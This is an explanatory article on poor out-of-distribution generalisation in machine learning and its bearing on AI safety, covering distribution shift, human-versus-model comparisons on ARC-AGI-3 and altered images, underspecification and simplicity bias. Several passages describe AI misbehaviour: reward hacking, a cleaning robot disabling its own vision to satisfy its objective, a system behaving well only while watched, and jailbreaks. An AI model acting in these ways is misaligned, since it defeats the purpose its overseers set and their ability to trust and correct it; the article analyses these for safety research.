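# Poor out-of-distribution generalisation in machine learning and what it means for AI safety

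## What out-of-distribution generalisation is and why it is linked to safety

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which computers learn tasks from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. The training distribution is the range of situations those examples come from, together with how often each occurs. In use, a system usually encounters a different mix of situations, and any such difference is called a distribution shift. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if inputs like it were absent or very rare in the training distribution. Out-of-distribution generalisation means performing well on such inputs. Robust generalisation is the more demanding ideal of behaving as intended across a wide range of them, including rare and hostile ones.

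*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes a simple failure in which a program that learned to detect cows from pictures of grassy fields may rely on the grass, and so miss a cow standing on sand. Testing the program on more pictures of fields would not reveal the problem. Such failures are a safety concern because nobody can show a system every situation in advance.

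### Training, fine-tuning and reward

Krueger (2021), in *AI Alignment and Generalization in Deep Learning*, divides the design of a learning system into four choices: the data, the model, the training signal and the learning algorithm. His example is LeNet, a classic program for reading handwritten digits. The data are images of digits with their correct labels. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers (parameters) that turns an image into a probability for each digit from 0 to 9. The training signal is a loss, a penalty that grows as the network gives the right digit less probability and becomes severe when the network is confidently wrong. The learning algorithm repeatedly estimates which small change to the parameters would reduce the loss fastest, and makes that change.

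Language models, the systems behind chatbots, start in much the same way. In pre-training, they learn from an enormous collection of writing to predict the next piece of text from the text before it. They are then fine-tuned, which means trained further on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as good replies to users' requests.

Reinforcement learning trains a system without model answers. The system acts, and a number called the reward scores the outcome. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The algorithm then makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The textbook chapter *Goal Misgeneralization* contains a comparison from Sam Ringer that fits this process better than a dog learning to sit because it likes biscuits. A breeder tells a hundred dogs to sit, breeds only from those that do, and repeats this for generations. The breeder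 ends up with dogs that sit on command, though none was ever given a biscuit. Reward likewise selects behaviour but does not determine what aim, if any, lies behind it.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua point out that each of these stages minimises an average loss over some distribution. In reinforcement learning, the distribution is over tasks and the loss is the reward with its sign reversed.

### Loss in training, loss in use and the worst case

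Write $x$ for an input, $y$ for the right answer, $f$ for the trained system and $\ell(f(x),y)$ for the loss on one example. If $P$ is the training distribution, the expected loss on it is

$$R_P(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)].$$

Developers cannot compute this exactly, since they know $P$ only through samples. They estimate it on a test set, examples that they kept out of training. The usual practice is to split one collection of data at random, so that the training and test examples both come from $P$. A good test score is then sound evidence about $R_P(f)$. What matters in use, though, is the expected loss $R_Q(f)$ on the deployment distribution $Q$. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the difference a term of its own:

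$$R_Q(f)=R_P(f)+\Delta_{P\to Q}(f).$$

The last term, $\Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$, is the change in risk due to the shift from $P$ to $Q$. Classical learning theory explains how the measured loss approaches $R_P(f)$ as the number of examples grows, but it does not bound $\Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$ without an assumption about how $Q$ relates to $P$.

An invented example shows how large the term can be. Suppose that 99 in 100 road scenes in a driving system's training data are routine and one contains a hazard, and that the system errs on 1% of routine scenes and 50% of hazards. Its expected error on $P$ is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.50, or about 1.5%. If the same system drives in a district where half the scenes contain a hazard, its expected error is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.50, or 25.5%. The system has not changed, so the increase of 24 percentage points comes entirely from the shift.

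Often nobody knows which $Q$ the system will meet. One can then name a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of plausible deployment distributions and look at the worst of them:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f)=\sup_{Q\in\mathcal{Q}} R_Q(f),$$

where sup stands for the highest value that the loss reaches or approaches within the set. If the driving system might meet any mixture of routine and hazardous scenes, its worst-case error is 50%. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, describe a family of training methods, distributionally robust optimisation, that minimises a quantity of this kind directly. Everything then hangs on the choice of $\mathcal{Q}$. Zhao warns that too wide a set makes the task impossible, since it includes worlds in which the right answers are arbitrary, while too narrow a set may leave out the very shift that occurs.

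Average-case and worst-case performance can also rank two systems in opposite orders. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua imagine two driving models trained to imitate people. Model A predicts more accurately how far a human would drift left or right on a wide road, while model B responds better to rare hazards. Wide roads are more common than hazards, so A can have the lower average loss, which is the measure its developers optimised, even if it assigns a 50% probability to hitting an obstacle.

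### Changed inputs and changed answers

Covariate shift changes which inputs appear but not the correct answer for each input. Formally, $P(x)\neq Q(x)$ but $P(y\mid x)=Q(y\mid x)$, where $P$ is the distribution in training and $Q$ is the distribution in use. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program trained on pictures of dogs on grass that later meets a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, where the correct label is still "dog".

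Other shifts, called concept shifts, change the relation between input and answer, so that $P(y\mid x)\neq Q(y\mid x)$. Tamang and colleagues include the case of a fox shown to a program that has only sorted dogs from cats, for which neither of its answers is right. They also mention models that predict electricity demand from the time of use, temperature and humidity, and that fail as the climate changes and households adopt renewable energy. The same readings on a hot afternoon may now correspond to a different level of demand than they did ten years ago.

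The distinction determines which repairs can work. If only the inputs have changed, developers can give more weight to training examples that resemble the new situation, in proportion to $Q(x)/P(x)$. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an early source of the safety concern, noted two problems with this method. The weights vary wildly unless $P$ and $Q$ are close together. Worse, nobody can test the assumption that the relation between inputs and right answers has stayed the same, because right answers are scarce or missing once a system is in use, so a repair that relies on this assumption can fail without anyone noticing.

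Inputs that never occurred in training pose a further difficulty. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that the existing definition of concept shift fails when the two distributions cover different inputs, because where $P$ has no examples, there is no old relation to compare with the new one. The training distribution also has no sharp border. As Krueger observes, two distributions can overlap, and an example in the overlap could have come from either.

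### Robustness and sample efficiency

People often conflate robust generalisation with sample efficiency, the ability to learn from few examples. Dwarkesh Patel drew some distinctions in *Ilya Sutskever*, a November 2025 interview with the OpenAI co-founder who later started the company Safe Superintelligence. He asked why models need so much more data than people and, separately, why it is so much harder to teach a model what one wants than to teach a person, even when the amount of data is not the issue. Later, he compared models with a teenager learning to drive and said that the teenager needs fewer samples and, as a separate advantage, is more robust.

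Sample efficiency concerns how many examples from $P$ a learner needs before $R_P(f)$ is low. Robustness concerns $R_Q(f)$, or the worst case over $\mathcal{Q}$. A system could have either without the other. For example, it could learn its training distribution from a handful of examples and still fail outside it.

Zhao gives a short proof that no number of training examples can guarantee right answers on inputs that never occur in training. The proof uses a set of such inputs, $A$, that do occur in use, and two worlds in which the right answers are opposite on $A$ and the same everywhere else. Both worlds produce the same training data, so a learner arrives at the same system in both, and that system must be wrong on $A$ in at least one of them. Benjamin Plaut gives an everyday example in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a 2026 research agenda. A robot learns to make coffee on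 a counter that holds only mugs and ingredients, but in use a vase stands in the way. Breaking the vase might be bad, good or neutral, and the training data are compatible with all three.

A different kind of data would help the robot, as would a built-in bias towards the right answer. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theory accounts for this by counting both the total number of examples and the number of distinct requirements they come from, such as stopping fully at stop signs or avoiding hazards. More examples teach the learner more about requirements it has already encountered, but only more requirements widen the coverage. Both quantities also matter when testing a finished system. In their simplest scheme, estimating to within an error $\epsilon$ how far success carries over to unseen requirements takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ fresh requirements, but only about $1/\epsilon$ examples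 of each.

### The link to safety

Amodei and colleagues wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. They gave the example of a cleaning robot. Harsh materials that worked well on a factory floor could do damage in an office, and the robot might try to wash office pets with soap if it had never encountered pets before. They worried most about errors made with high confidence. They reported that speech recognisers trained on clean recordings do very badly on noisy ones and often assign high confidence to the wrong transcript, so nothing prompts a person to check.

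In that paper, distribution shift was one of five problems. Another was reward hacking, in which a system scores well in a way that defeats the purpose of the score. Plaut gives distribution shift a much larger role, using an argument he calls simplified. The system presumably did nothing bad in training, or its developers would not have released it. If it does something bad in use, the likely cause is therefore some difference between training and use.

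Many failures fit this pattern. Plaut cites neural networks that learned to detect pneumonia from one hospital's X-rays and did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. He also cites a self-driving car that hit a pedestrian, which US accident investigators found happened partly because the car could not identify someone crossing away from a crosswalk. He includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to give help it was trained to refuse, because they are a shift chosen by an adversary. Goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues an aim that matched the intended one only in training, also fits.

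Plaut applies the argument even to a system that behaves well only while people are watching. Its hidden goal, if it has one, can't be inspected, so he proposes asking whether its good behaviour generalises from supervised to unsupervised situations, which can be tested. But the argument can be applied to almost any failure in use, since almost all of them follow some change, and calling that change a distribution shift does not yet explain why the system responded as it did. Plaut grants that it is still useful to talk about goals, because a system that tries to be safe and fails is different from one that doesn't try.

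Deception is only one route to such failures. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) starts from the observation that standard training shapes behaviour fairly reliably on familiar inputs, but that models can go wrong for various reasons when the inputs shift. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) has a similar premise, that developers reinforce good behaviour in training and hope the same tendencies will appear in use.

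Plaut lists four kinds of problem that his argument doesn't cover. The first is a fault that was present in training but so rare that testers missed it. If a fault appears on one input in 100,000, a test of 10,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of missing it, yet it will appear about ten times in a million uses, even if $Q$ equals $P$ throughout. The second is a fault that developers find and decide to accept. The third is harm from interactions between many agents that each behave safely alone. Adding agents is a kind of distribution shift, but not really what people mean by misgeneralisation. The fourth is privacy, whose underlying technical problems seem to him largely unrelated to generalisation. The exception for rare faults is the least clear-cut, because some of them would count as OOD failures if the definition included inputs thinly covered in training. Plaut uses a narrower definition,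 which excludes anything that already went wrong in the training environment.

In the interview with Patel, Sutskever made the stronger suggestion that unreliable generalisation may help explain why alignment, the task of getting AI systems to act as people intend, is hard. He said one could describe as fragile both a system's ability to learn human values and its ability to optimise them, then asked, "Are these not all instances of unreliable generalization?" He also wondered why people seem to generalise so much better, and what would happen if models generalised equally well, but said these questions are for now "still unanswerable". He gave no experiment or proof for the suggestion.

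A system might correctly judge every case that people had labelled for it and still misjudge cases unlike them, which is an ordinary failure under distribution shift. The system can also cause part of the shift itself, because searching for actions that score highly under its learned values can lead it into situations that its training never covered. Zhao describes this danger for models trained on human preferences, which strong optimisation can push into regions where the data barely constrain the learned score.

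The main obstacle to treating every safety problem as a generalisation problem is that designers can specify the wrong objective. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues put such accidents in a separate class because a wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can satisfy that objective by disabling its own vision. Better generalisation would help only if the written objective were treated as an incomplete sample of what the designers wanted, from which the robot should infer the rest. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua take roughly this approach, replacing the single objective with many specific requirements and asking whether success on some extends to the others. They do not claim that this solves alignment. Someone must still choose requirements that capture what people intend, and there is no general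 account yet of when learning will carry over to the requirements left out.

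## How learned systems compare with people on unfamiliar inputs

Sutskever wondered why people generalise so much better than models, assuming that they do. Researchers can test this assumption by giving people and models the same unfamiliar inputs. The results depend heavily on which part of the task is unfamiliar. In some experiments, the image is strange but the correct answer is an everyday one such as "cat". Others use a game without telling the player its goal. In mathematics, the unfamiliar part may be the answer to a famous question that nobody has solved.

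### Recognising objects in altered images

A photograph of a cat offers several clues to what it shows, including the outline, the parts inside the outline and the texture of the fur. In a study published in *iScience* on September 17, 2026, a team led by Biyu He of New York University altered these clues independently in pictures of cats, butterflies, cars, corn on the cob and other common objects, then showed the pictures to people and to more than 200 neural networks. *200 AI Models Share One Surprising Blind Spot* (Voss, 2026) reports that networks of every design did worse than people when overall shape was the only clue left.

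The study involved so many networks that the weakness is unlikely to belong to one design. According to Voss, the study also concludes that the problem is structural and not a matter of data or scale. That is harder to accept, because networks of different designs can share a weakness if they share a kind of training. The team's own leading hypothesis is about training. It holds that texture predicts the label so reliably in large collections of photographs that networks come to depend on it. If so, different training pictures might help. Voss lists synthetic images and 3D models among the possible remedies, but the team did not measure how much any remedy would help. Voss reports the direction of the difference but no accuracies, so its size remains unclear.

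An outline is also only part of an object's shape. *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* (2026), in *PLOS ONE*, starts from the finding that people rely heavily on shape while networks tend to rely on texture. It notes that many tests of this looked only at the outer contour, although shading, attached shadows and inner contours also convey shape, especially from unusual angles. The paper therefore introduces sets of 120,000 images in which 3D objects, seen from many viewpoints, have the wrong texture. A network could do badly on silhouettes and still use these other shape cues to some extent.

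*Rate-Distortion Signatures of Generalization and Information Trade-off* (Caglar, Mediano and Lin, 2026) examines whether training that makes networks more robust also makes them generalise more like people. It uses two existing datasets, of roughly 83,000 and 85,000 trials, in which people sorted images into 16 categories. The images were distorted in twelve ways, such as blur, rotation, low contrast and noise, at increasing strengths. The paper compares people with 18 vision models, the newest from 2022, and with a further group of networks trained on distorted images.

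Accuracy alone does not show which mistakes a system makes. Two systems can be wrong equally often, though one takes a blurred cat for a dog and the other takes it for a lorry. Caglar and colleagues therefore tabulated how often each system gave each answer to each category. From these confusions they inferred a cost $d(x,\hat{x})$ for answering $\hat{x}$ when the true category is $x$, with frequent confusions counting as cheap. They then applied a formula from information theory:

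$$R(D)=\min_{p(\hat{x}\mid x):\;\mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})]\le D} I(X;\hat{X}).$$

$I$ is the mutual information between true categories and answers, which measures how much one can learn about the categories from the answers. $R(D)$ is the least mutual information a system needs to keep its average loss at or below $D$. Where the curve is steep, each further reduction in loss requires much more information. The team says a curve has high curvature when its slope varies a lot. The information requirement then changes abruptly, and they interpret this as a sign of brittleness.

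People's curves were gentler and more even than those of most model families, and the difference remained after accounting for accuracy. CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, did not differ significantly from people in accuracy, but its curve was steeper and less even. Vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, were closest to people in evenness, with no detectable difference.

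Networks given robustness training on one distortion or a mixture of them were more accurate than people. Their slopes no longer differed detectably from human slopes, but their curvature fell from above the human value to below it. A third group, trained on a distorted version of the 16-category images, moved closer to people in both slope and curvature but was less accurate than they were. Robustness training can therefore make networks more accurate than people without reproducing the human pattern of generalisation.

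It is less clear whether that matters for safety. Caglar and colleagues recommend low curvature where a system should degrade smoothly, and the noise-trained networks did better than people on that measure. Their training had also included some of the distortions, so those were no longer out-of-distribution for them. The work covers one set of distortions and 16 categories, and it leaves out networks trained to resist adversarial examples.

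### Puzzles that come without rules

The main difficulty in testing reasoning is making sure that a problem is new to the model. One approach is to change how a problem looks while keeping its structure and difficulty, for instance by setting a letter puzzle in a shuffled alphabet. A solver who understands the rule should solve both versions, so a much lower score on the altered version suggests that success on the original depended on its familiar form. Another approach is to write puzzles unlike any already published.

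François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks, and by 2024 the best competition score was 53.5%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). A harder version, ARC-AGI-2, followed in March 2025. The winning score on it rose from 24% that year to 91.25% in December 2026, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

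The foundation that now runs the tests, which Chollet co-founded, is cautious about such scores because it believes that training data came to cover the first two versions densely, by accident or design. A developer can have a model invent similar tasks, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked, repeating this until there are millions of examples. The private tasks are then no longer out-of-distribution, even though none of them has leaked.

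The foundation's evidence includes a run of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids of bare numbers. The model called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. ARC tasks use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor any colour code. Reassigning the numbers would preserve each puzzle's structure and remove the help that comes from knowing the code. Faisal mentions another result that fits the foundation's suspicion. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, though nobody would credit a model that small with broad reasoning ability.

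ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys or select a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. The designers used only basic notions such as objects, symmetry, gravity and agents with intentions, and excluded letters, numbers and cultural symbols. They kept 110 of the games private, and made these harder than the 25 public ones and deliberately different from them.

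The score measures how quickly a player learns. If the human reference for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the model earns

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

with a cap on the credit for beating the reference. If a person needs 10 actions and the model needs 100, the model gets 1%. Later levels weigh more, and an unfinished level earns nothing. In a game with five levels, a model that completes only the first gets at most 1/15 of the marks, or 6.7%. The percentages are therefore not shares of games solved. A model that finished every level of every game but took twice as many actions as the reference would score 25%.

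When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score was 7.8% by July. The largest jump came on September 3, when ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same model. Faisal gives the December figures.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | With provider adapter |
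|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | not given |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | not given |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not given |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The two columns differ in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. In the standard setup, Astra's best score was 62.7%, compared with 7.8% for Sol. A widely shared comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% mixes the two setups, using Astra's score with the adapter and Sol's without it, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7%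 even when its reasoning effort was set to none, 34 points more than its best score without the adapter.

Much of the apparent inability to learn new games was therefore a failure to retain what the model had already worked out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made the same point about GPT-5.6 Sol in July. No leading model had got past the first level of one public game in the official setup, but Sol completed all six levels when its reasoning was retained and its history condensed.

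Software around a model can also do some of the problem-solving, which makes such results harder to interpret. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and plan with it. They reported 99% on the public games without changing the models' parameters. However, ARC Prize had not verified the score, and their procedure reran low-scoring games with another model and kept the better result. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper rejects public-set scores as a measure of progress because developers can study those games. In the foundation's own trials, a harness built around three of the games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on a different one.

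### Proofs that nobody had found

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence against the idea that models can only recombine what they have seen. Faisal reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that a basic logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. No training set contained either result. Many published papers had assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so imitating the literature would have led away from the answer. The usual comparison with people is reversed on both problems, which generations of mathematicians had failed to solve.

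These results rule out retrieval as an explanation, but their novelty is of a different kind from that of an unfamiliar input. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis appears in many textbooks, so the input is familiar and only the proof was new. With a silhouette of a cat, the image is unusual but the right answer is ordinary. A system that succeeds at the first task may still fail at the second.

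By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem in mathematics, but it scored 7.8% on games that members of the public complete without training. OpenAI attributed much of the low score to the test setup, and the tripled scores support that explanation. But even three times 7.8% would have been far below the human reference score.

People or a program can also verify a proof step by step, an unusually good check that lets a search fail many times and still succeed. Suppose each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$. With a perfect checker, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^n$, which is 99.3% for $p=1\%$ and $n=500$. If there is no checker and every attempt counts, the chance of no failures is $p^n$, so a system that is right 99% of the time has only a 0.7% chance of getting through 500 attempts without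 an error. The first system could therefore be very good at finding proofs, even though the second, which is far more reliable on any single attempt, would be unsafe as a driver.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that reasoning models can automate a field if they already know enough about it and if it offers exact feedback on answers. Mathematics meets both conditions. The paper treats this dependence on knowledge as a fundamental difference from human reasoning, and in April 2026 it said that paradigm-shifting innovation was well beyond what machines could do. The autumn's results make that claim about innovation look too confident. According to Faisal, the organisers now say that models can work exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them, and are planning another test, ARC-AGI-4, for tasks that require new ideas.

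Formalising a problem also settles what counts as success. The coffee robot that encounters a vase has no such standard, because its training data do not determine whether breaking the vase is acceptable. A system's proof of a famous theorem is therefore little evidence of how it would act when its training data leave such a question open. ARC-AGI-3 is somewhat closer to the robot's situation, since players must discover the goal for themselves, but the game confirms that they have found it by ending the level.

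### Whether the comparison is fair

People's 100% score on ARC-AGI-3 is a group result. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of 458 members of the public in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. Each person got one attempt at each game and was paid about $130 for the session, plus $5 for every game completed. The organisers kept a game only if at least two people had completed it independently. In the published records of the 25 public games, players completed the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one of these games completed it, but only 2 of the 14 who tried another did.

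Each level's reference is the median player among those who completed it, so people who gave up or got stuck do not lower the standard. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. A model that scores near 100% has therefore outperformed the typical successful player, and the typical player by a wide margin.

People struggled with the older puzzles as well. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites an independent study of 1,729 crowd-workers, who averaged 76% on ARC-AGI-1's training tasks and 64% on its public evaluation tasks. The ARC team prefers to emphasise that 99% of the evaluation tasks were solved by at least one of the ten workers assigned to them. That figure measures what ten people achieve between them rather than how well an average person does.

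The selection of games also favours people. Designers revised or discarded games that the human panel found too hard, but did not do the same for games that models found too hard. Such a test can show that models lack something people have, but not how often people would outperform models on unfamiliar problems in general, because it leaves out problems that people cannot solve.

In vision, people start with an advantage in experience. Caglar and colleagues observe that changes in texture, contrast and viewpoint are common in everyday seeing but often scarce in training data. An image of a car in fog may be out-of-distribution for a network but familiar to a commuter. People may also have evolved useful assumptions about objects. The noise-trained networks were more accurate than people, but they had trained on distortions that people rarely see. Both comparisons therefore mix differences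 in the ability to generalise with differences in the range of inputs each side had already seen.

ARC-AGI-3 narrows this difference by relying only on basic notions, and ARC Prize gave people and models the same instructions. People still see a coloured picture, while models receive a grid of colour codes. ARC Prize argues that models can read this format, because Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one of the games. Memory is the larger issue. People keep their train of thought between moves, so the provider adapter is closer than the standard setup to the conditions people play under, although the standard setup treats competing models more equally.

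The scoring is also generous to models because it counts only moves, and a model may reason at any length before it acts. Astra's 99.9% run shows that it needs few moves to learn a game, but the run cost $18,817 for the 55 games in the set, or about $342 a game. That is more than ARC Prize paid a participant for a whole session.

Some of the improvement since March may come from practice on similar games. Keeping the test games private prevents memorisation but does not stop a developer from generating imitations, which the foundation suspects happened with the earlier versions. ARC Prize did find signs of real learning in Astra's notes, where the model recorded each game's mechanics as compact logical rules. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of claims made for deep learning, accepted this as a genuine advance but wrote, "What we don't know is how robust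 that capability is." Better scores on more games of the same kind would not resolve that doubt. Tests of a quite different kind, which developers had no time to prepare for, would be better evidence.

### The size and location of the gap

The gap between models and people on unfamiliar inputs varies by measure, and on some measures it has closed. In March 2026, the best model was more than 99 points below the human reference on ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games. By December, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the reference when it could keep its reasoning between moves, and the best model in the standard setup was about 19 points short. Current models can therefore learn an unfamiliar game from scratch. The remaining shortfall depends so much on memory that it is poor evidence of a general weakness in handling novelty.

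The evidence for a gap is better in vision, where more than 200 networks did worse than people when only shape was available. But the size of that gap is uncertain, and the networks were mostly specialised image classifiers, so the results may not apply to the large general-purpose models that now play ARC-AGI-3. On distorted photographs, networks can match or exceed people's average accuracy and still make a different pattern of errors. Predicting a network's mistakes by imagining what a person would find difficult may therefore fail, even if the network makes fewer mistakes overall.

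All of these scores are averages over inputs that experimenters chose without trying to find a model's weakest points, so they provide little evidence about worst-case performance. A system with a high average can still have serious weaknesses, as amateur players showed when they beat superhuman Go programs. A driver who meets a strange hazard has one attempt, no warning that the situation is new and nobody to check the decision first. None of these experiments compared people with current models under those conditions.

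## Why good training results leave new situations undecided

In the first weeks of an epidemic, the number of infected people grows roughly exponentially. A standard model explains this growth with two numbers, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the average time $D$ for which a person stays infectious. While nearly everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so early case counts are enough to estimate this difference, but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. A transmission rate of 0.3 a day with an infectious period of 10 days gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a rate of 0.7 a day with a period of 2 days. Both pairs of values fit the early counts, but the model predicts that the first epidemic will peak with about 30% of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5%.

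D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) used this model to introduce a general problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They simulated an epidemic that followed the equations exactly, then fitted $\beta$ and $D$ to the early counts by gradient descent, the usual learning algorithm. The forecasts varied widely depending on the arbitrary starting value chosen for $D$.

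### Equal test scores, different behaviour

A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many systems that do about equally well on held-out examples from the training distribution. These systems have nearly the same expected loss $R_P(f)$ but may differ greatly in $R_Q(f)$, the loss in use. Developers who select only for low $R_P(f)$ cannot favour the system they would want under $Q$, even if it is among the candidates. Incidental details such as the starting parameters then determine which system they get.

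To test how much such details matter, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on one set had no clear correlation with its accuracy on the other, so choosing the copy that did best on ordinary photographs would not have helped with pixelated ones.

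The team found similar variation in language models. They trained 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. All the versions agreed closely with human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. They then tested whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. Across the versions, the correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The seed therefore affected how strongly a version relied on gender stereotypes, and the ordinary test did not detect this.

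These experiments show that models with equal scores can still behave differently, but the differences between seeds are much smaller than the overall loss of accuracy. All 50 image classifiers were far less accurate on pixelated photographs, by about 56 points on average. Training with different seeds finds only a few of the rules that fit the data, and comparing the runs cannot reveal a bias they all share. The models are also old, though Plaut cites 2025 evidence that language models of all sizes still do worse under distribution shift.

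### Waterbirds on land

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019) introduces a set of images in which one such shared preference is easy to see. The images show birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and ducks, from landbirds. In the training images, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images.

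| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | about 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbirds | about 180 | about 3,490 |

A rule that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly, but it would be wrong on every waterbird on land and every landbird on water. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, to minimise average loss, and measured its accuracy on each of the four groups. They weighted the average test accuracy by each group's share of the training set.

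| Training | Average accuracy, test | Worst group, training | Worst group, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the data | 93.8% | 7.1% | 6.7% |
| 300 passes | 97.3% | 100% | 60.0% |

After one pass through the training data, the network behaved much like a rule that classifies each bird by its background. After 300 passes, it classified every training image correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land, but only 60% of new images from its worst group, where random guessing would get 50%. It had probably memorised many of the exceptions individually instead of learning to classify by the bird itself.

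The average accuracy barely registers this failure. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training set, so a network that got every one of them wrong would lose only 1.2 points. A random tenth of the images, held back as a test set, would contain about six of them. The same pattern appeared when the team trained a network to recognise hair colour in 162,770 photographs of celebrities, only 1,387 of which showed blond men. Average test accuracy was 94.8%, but accuracy on the worst group was 41.1%. (The team's main purpose was to test training methods that target the worst group, which a later section covers.)

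Unlike the early epidemic counts, the bird images include about 240 examples that contradict the wrong rule. The network still relied on the background, so missing information can't be the whole explanation.

### Why easy features come first

Early in training, gradient descent reduces the loss fastest by using features that are easy to compute and help on most examples. A model can often recognise water from colour and texture alone, but it needs a combination of finer details to tell a gull from a crow.

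A simplified calculation shows why a network that starts with the background is slow to learn about the bird. With the usual loss, each image's contribution to the next adjustment is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network currently gives to the right answer. At first $p$ is about 0.5 everywhere, so a feature that always matches the right answer, such as the bird's shape, receives an average push of 0.5. Now suppose the network has learned to follow the background with 95% confidence. Then $p$ is 0.95 on the 95% of images where the background matches the bird and 0.05 on the rest, and the average push towards the bird's shape is

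$$0.95\times0.05+0.05\times0.95=0.095.$$

This is less than a fifth of the original push. The network can still learn the bird's shape, but much more slowly, and meanwhile it can reduce the remaining loss by memorising exceptions.

Researchers call this tendency simplicity bias. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that networks first learn something close to a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted inputs, and learn more complex functions later. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines the bias and establishes it for networks with a single hidden layer.

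The bias towards simple features can be strong enough to lower ordinary test scores. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an artificial task with one simple feature that gives the wrong answer in about 5% of cases and several complex features that are always right. The networks used only the simple feature, so they made errors on 5% of new examples. Scrambling the complex features did not change their accuracy. An extensive search over training settings such as the learning rate did not help, though the paper notes that this doesn't prove the bias can't be overcome.

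*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) notes that researchers often credit a preference for simple rules with helping networks generalise at all, since a simple rule that fits many examples is less likely to do so by coincidence. But a rule that is simple for a network to compute may not be the one people meant it to learn, as with the bird images, where the preference favours a rule based on the background.

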